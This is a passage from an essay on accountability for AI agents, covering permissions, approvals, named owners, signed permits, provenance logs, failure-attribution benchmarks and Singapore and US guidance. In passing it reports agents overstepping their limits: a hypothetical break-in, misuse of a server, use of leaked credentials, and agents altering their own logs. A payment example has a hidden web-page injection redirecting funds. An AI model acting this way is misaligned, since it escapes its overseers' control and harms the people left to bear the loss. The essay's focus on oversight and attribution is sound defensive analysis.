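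The FDA requires a person to clear an AI agent's output, which keeps the agent in an advisory role. Its treatment of Purolea therefore doesn't clearly show that the law can concentrate responsibility without any of these conditions, even though a drug maker is responsible for its products whatever software it uses.

A university could meet the conditions by limiting its agent to three standard tests with reagents already known to be safe together. The vendor could then measure how often the agent fails, and an insurer could price the risk. But the university would lose much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose agent attractive.

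## Keeping a named party behind each action

A university can combine several looser measures instead of limiting its agent to a few standard tests. Each restores part of what the practitioner had when a model only advised: control over the action, knowledge of the risk, or a clear answer about who decided.

### Limits before the run, approvals during it

The university can regain control by limiting the agent's permissions before the run. It decides which files the agent can read, which suppliers it can pay and how much it can spend. Nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour as long as the purchasing system blocks everything outside those limits. Setting the limits takes work, and the system will block some harmless orders.

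Permissions fail when they allow something that nobody intended. PocketOS never meant to give its agent power over the live database, and OpenAI's agents used a server meant for installing software as a message board. Combinations of permissions are especially hard to judge. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every add-on passes its own safety review but the agent that combines them breaks a regulation. For example, an agent that is allowed to read patient files and send email can email patient files.

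Requiring approval for a step restores the approver's control over it and knowledge of it, provided they can see what the step will do. Asking only about irreversible or high-impact steps also limits approval fatigue. If only ten of an agent's 1,000 requests need approval, the approver can spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour. Approvals also cause delays, so an agent that has to wait for a sleeping user can't book a class that opens at midnight.

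Somebody also has to decide which steps count as high-impact, and that decision shouldn't depend on the agent. In IMDA's hypothetical case, the agent classed its break-in as high-impact and went ahead anyway. A payment service can enforce a threshold from outside the agent, but a $500 threshold lets through ten payments of $400 each, so it also needs a limit on the running total.

### An owner who can answer questions

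Naming an owner for each agent gives outsiders somebody to question. Agents now send code to open-source software projects, so these projects have had to decide what such a person should be able to do. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the rules of six projects and foundations. One of the most demanding comes from LLVM, which makes software for building compilers. Its contributors must read everything the AI wrote before they ask for a review, and they must be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari interpret this as a duty to answer without going back to the AI. An owner who can answer this way also meets the knowledge condition.

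SymPy, a mathematics library, had no such rule when the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh proposed a change to it. Two days earlier, the agent had approached matplotlib, which already banned autonomous agents. SymPy's policy assumed that a person stood behind every contribution, but someone wrote on the project's mailing list, "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing." Manita himself proposed an amendment, but SymPy had not adopted it by 7 May 2026.

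Taking ownership of an agent's actions takes time, which offsets some of the benefit of delegating. Naming an owner doesn't work if the name is false, the owner has left the organisation, or one employee nominally owns 300 agents. Ownership is also difficult to check, because a contributor could let an agent write his answers to the reviewers.

### Proof of authority

The university's list of owners doesn't help a supplier who receives an order from software he knows nothing about. An agent identifier is a label sent with each of the agent's requests, and a registry links it to an owner, as with a car's number plate.

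Signed delegation adds proof of the agent's authority. The chemist's system issues a digital permit that states what the agent may do, for whom and until when, and signs it with a secret key. The supplier can use the matching public key to check that the permit came from that system and that nobody has altered it. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, it issues a second permit, which can narrow the original limits but not widen them.

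Identifiers and permits mainly make it possible again to find the responsible party. If an agent uses the chemist's password, its orders look the same as hers. Permits also add some control if the supplier's system refuses orders that exceed them.

For this to work, suppliers, banks and software vendors have to agree on a format, and somebody has to run the registry and protect the keys. Owners lose some privacy, though a registry could keep their names confidential unless a court asks for them. A signature proves only that somebody used the key, so a thief can sign with a stolen one, just as OpenAI's agents could use login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

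### One payment through three pairs of hands

A provenance record links each action to the instruction, permission and party behind it. It restores no control unless somebody monitors it during the run. Its main use is to help investigators find out afterwards who could have prevented the harm and what they knew.

Suppose the chemist tells a purchasing agent to buy solvent for up to $500 from one of the university's approved suppliers. The purchasing agent delegates the payment to a sub-agent made by another company. By the next morning, $4,800 has gone to a supplier nobody has heard of.

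The bank statement contains the university's account, the amount and the payee, which is not enough to assign the fault. For each link in the chain, the investigator needs:

- the exact instruction it received, and the one it passed on
- the permit in force, including its limit, its expiry time and who set it
- everything else the software read before acting, such as web pages and emails
- the request to the payment service, and the reply
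- any approval, with the approver's name and a copy of the screen that person saw
- the version of each component, and the company that answers for it

| What the investigator finds | Who should explain it first |
|---|---|
| The chemist typed $5,000 instead of $500 | The chemist |
| The chemist typed $500, but the purchasing agent passed on $5,000 | The purchasing agent's vendor |
| The sub-agent received a limit of $500 and requested $4,800 | The sub-agent's vendor, and the payment service if it had the permit |
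| A web page contained hidden instructions to pay the new supplier | The attacker, and the sub-agent's vendor for letting a web page redirect a payment |
| A clerk approved the payment on a screen that left out the payee | Whoever designed the screen, then the clerk |

Several rows may apply at once. In every case the university also has to explain why its account allowed a $4,800 payment for a $500 job.

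A record this complete is expensive to store and full of sensitive material, such as card numbers and private emails. It can also stop where one company's system ends, because the sub-agent's vendor may refuse to share its part. An agent with access to its own log may change it, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale, so the log should be kept on a system that the agent can't write to.

### Finding the step that went wrong

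Even with a complete record, somebody has to work out which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents that were answering research questions. Three experts marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial judgements.

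Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the same logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the decisive step in only about 9% of cases. Going step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%.

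Results have improved a good deal since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the visible failure through the steps that passed the error along. They then use a model to judge whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by asking them directly to attribute failures.

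| Results on Who&When | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model on each measure | Short | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model on each measure | Long | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only about 28 long logs, so 39.3% is 11 correct answers. *ASCon* (2026) reports higher accuracies, 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step, on a different collection of failures in coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

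On long logs, the best tools tested on Who&When pick the wrong step about six times in ten. That may be good enough to give an investigator some leads, but not to decide who pays. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods could usually identify which agent failed most often across many logs. This would help an owner decide what to repair, but it wouldn't help someone harmed in one run.

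Better records make it easier to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's inputs and the design of the system. With these records, an AI investigator named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, as in Who&When, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised the step accuracy to 33%. In the payment case, a record that left out what the sub-agent read would hide the malicious web page.

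Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of a simulated customer-service agent, looking for an action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible.

Naagarajan and Streif label such a failure at the point where the agent gave up. On three sets made up mostly of these cases, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, without anyone reading the log. Rules of this kind score no more than 16% on Who&When, so they don't explain the results in the table. But their high scores on the other three sets show that a high score can reflect how researchers labelled the failures. When an agent fails by omission, an investigator has to ask whose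 job it was to make sure the work got finished.

### From a record to a share of responsibility

Hu and colleagues want to use provenance records to calculate how much responsibility each party bears. They define a party's causal contribution as

*κ* = *P*(harm | what happened) − *P*(harm | the same events with that party's decisions neutralised)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to *κ* if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, so the shares always add up to 1.

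Suppose the wrong payment had a 40% chance, given how everybody had set things up. If the sub-agent's vendor had made its software check payees, the chance would have been 10%, so the vendor's *κ* is 0.3. If the university had capped payments, the chance would have been 20%, so the university's *κ* is 0.2. If both could have foreseen the loss, the vendor's share is 1.5 times the university's.

The formula breaks down when either failure alone would have caused the loss. Neutralising just one wouldn't prevent it, so both parties have a *κ* of 0 and all the responsibility goes to institutions. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this by giving each party 1/2. Hu and colleagues hold institutions responsible only if they had the authority and capacity to prevent or absorb the harm. If they didn't, calling the responsibility institutional doesn't close the responsibility gap.

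Nobody can observe *κ* directly. Hu and colleagues tested whether software can predict from a partial record that an agent is about to fail, which is easier. They trained monitors on four benchmarks, including web browsing, customer service and command-line work. The monitors did clearly better than chance and better than a language model without special training. In the browsing tasks, the strongest warning sign was an early return to the homepage, which happened on average a quarter of the way through the run.

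Such a warning could restore some control by giving a person time to stop the run, but it doesn't identify who is at fault. Hu and colleagues hold the developer of an add-on responsible for a badly aimed search and the platform operator responsible for a detour to Google, but these are illustrations that no experiment tested.

They also answer the objection that detailed records are costly and favour large companies. In their view, a lack of trust is what holds agents back, and records would help build that trust. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small vendor would still have to pay for the records before seeing any benefit.

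### What companies disclose, and what governments ask for

Outsiders currently have little information about AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Most of the agents do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI, so a supplier might not know that an agent had placed an order. Nearly all depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which means a flaw in one model could appear in many vendors' products.

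According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, browser agents run at the two highest of five autonomy levels, where the user only approves or observes, with few chances to intervene during a run. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclose any safety evaluations.

The Index measures what companies publish, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. A company may have good controls that it hasn't described, and some have probably published more since. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

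Singapore has published the more complete guidance for organisations that use agents. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, updated to version 1.5 in May 2026, is separate from its paper on liability. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and train and inform users. This includes restricting an agent's tools and data, giving it an identity linked to a person or department, and requiring approval for steps such as deleting data or making payments. Organisations should also check that the people giving approval are still paying attention.

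In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents, prove that they may act for a particular user, limit their access and log their actions. The paper proposes building on standards that companies already use for logins and permissions, such as OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The same month, NIST also launched a broader initiative on standards for agents.

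Neither effort binds private companies. The Singapore framework is voluntary, and the NIST paper proposes a project and asks for comments. Both could still gain some legal force indirectly. A customer can write a standard into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might ask why it ignored well-known guidance. Existing duties, such as those under data protection law, apply whether or not a company follows either document.

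### Logs don't assign duties

One could object that even a perfect log records only what happened, while responsibility depends on who ought to have done what. The benchmarks support this objection. Suppose a sub-agent invents a bank account number and a checking agent lets it through. Who&When's rule attributes the failure to the sub-agent, because its mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues' rule attributes it to the checking agent, because the run was recoverable until that agent missed the error.

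The log is the same in both cases, but the investigator would go to a different vendor under each rule. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such ambiguity with a benchmark that allows for more than one expert view of a failure.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to assign duties before the run, as King's responsibility map does, rather than to do without logs. If the contract makes the checking agent's vendor responsible for verifying account numbers, an investigator can use the log to find out whether the agent verified them. The vendor could claim that its software never received the number if there were no log, or admit that it did but deny that checking it was the vendor's job if there were no contract.

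### An owner who can't intervene

A named owner may also become a scapegoat. If a manager names a junior chemist as the agent's owner but keeps the power to change its permissions, the university has formally created a moral crumple zone, in which the chemist can be blamed for actions they had little power to prevent.

King's requirements for an approver also apply to an owner, who must be able to refuse deployment, narrow permissions and stop a run without asking anyone. A stop button still would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone within nine seconds. It is fair to hold an owner responsible for the limits she set beforehand and for how she responded to warnings, but not for failing to react within seconds.

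An organisation can test whether its owners have real power by holding unannounced drills and measuring how long they take to stop an agent. It can also look at what happened to the last owner who paused one. If she had to justify the lost work and the next owner never paused anything, owners probably lack real power. If a manager overrules an owner and restarts the agent, the record should include his name and his reason, because he is then responsible for the decision.
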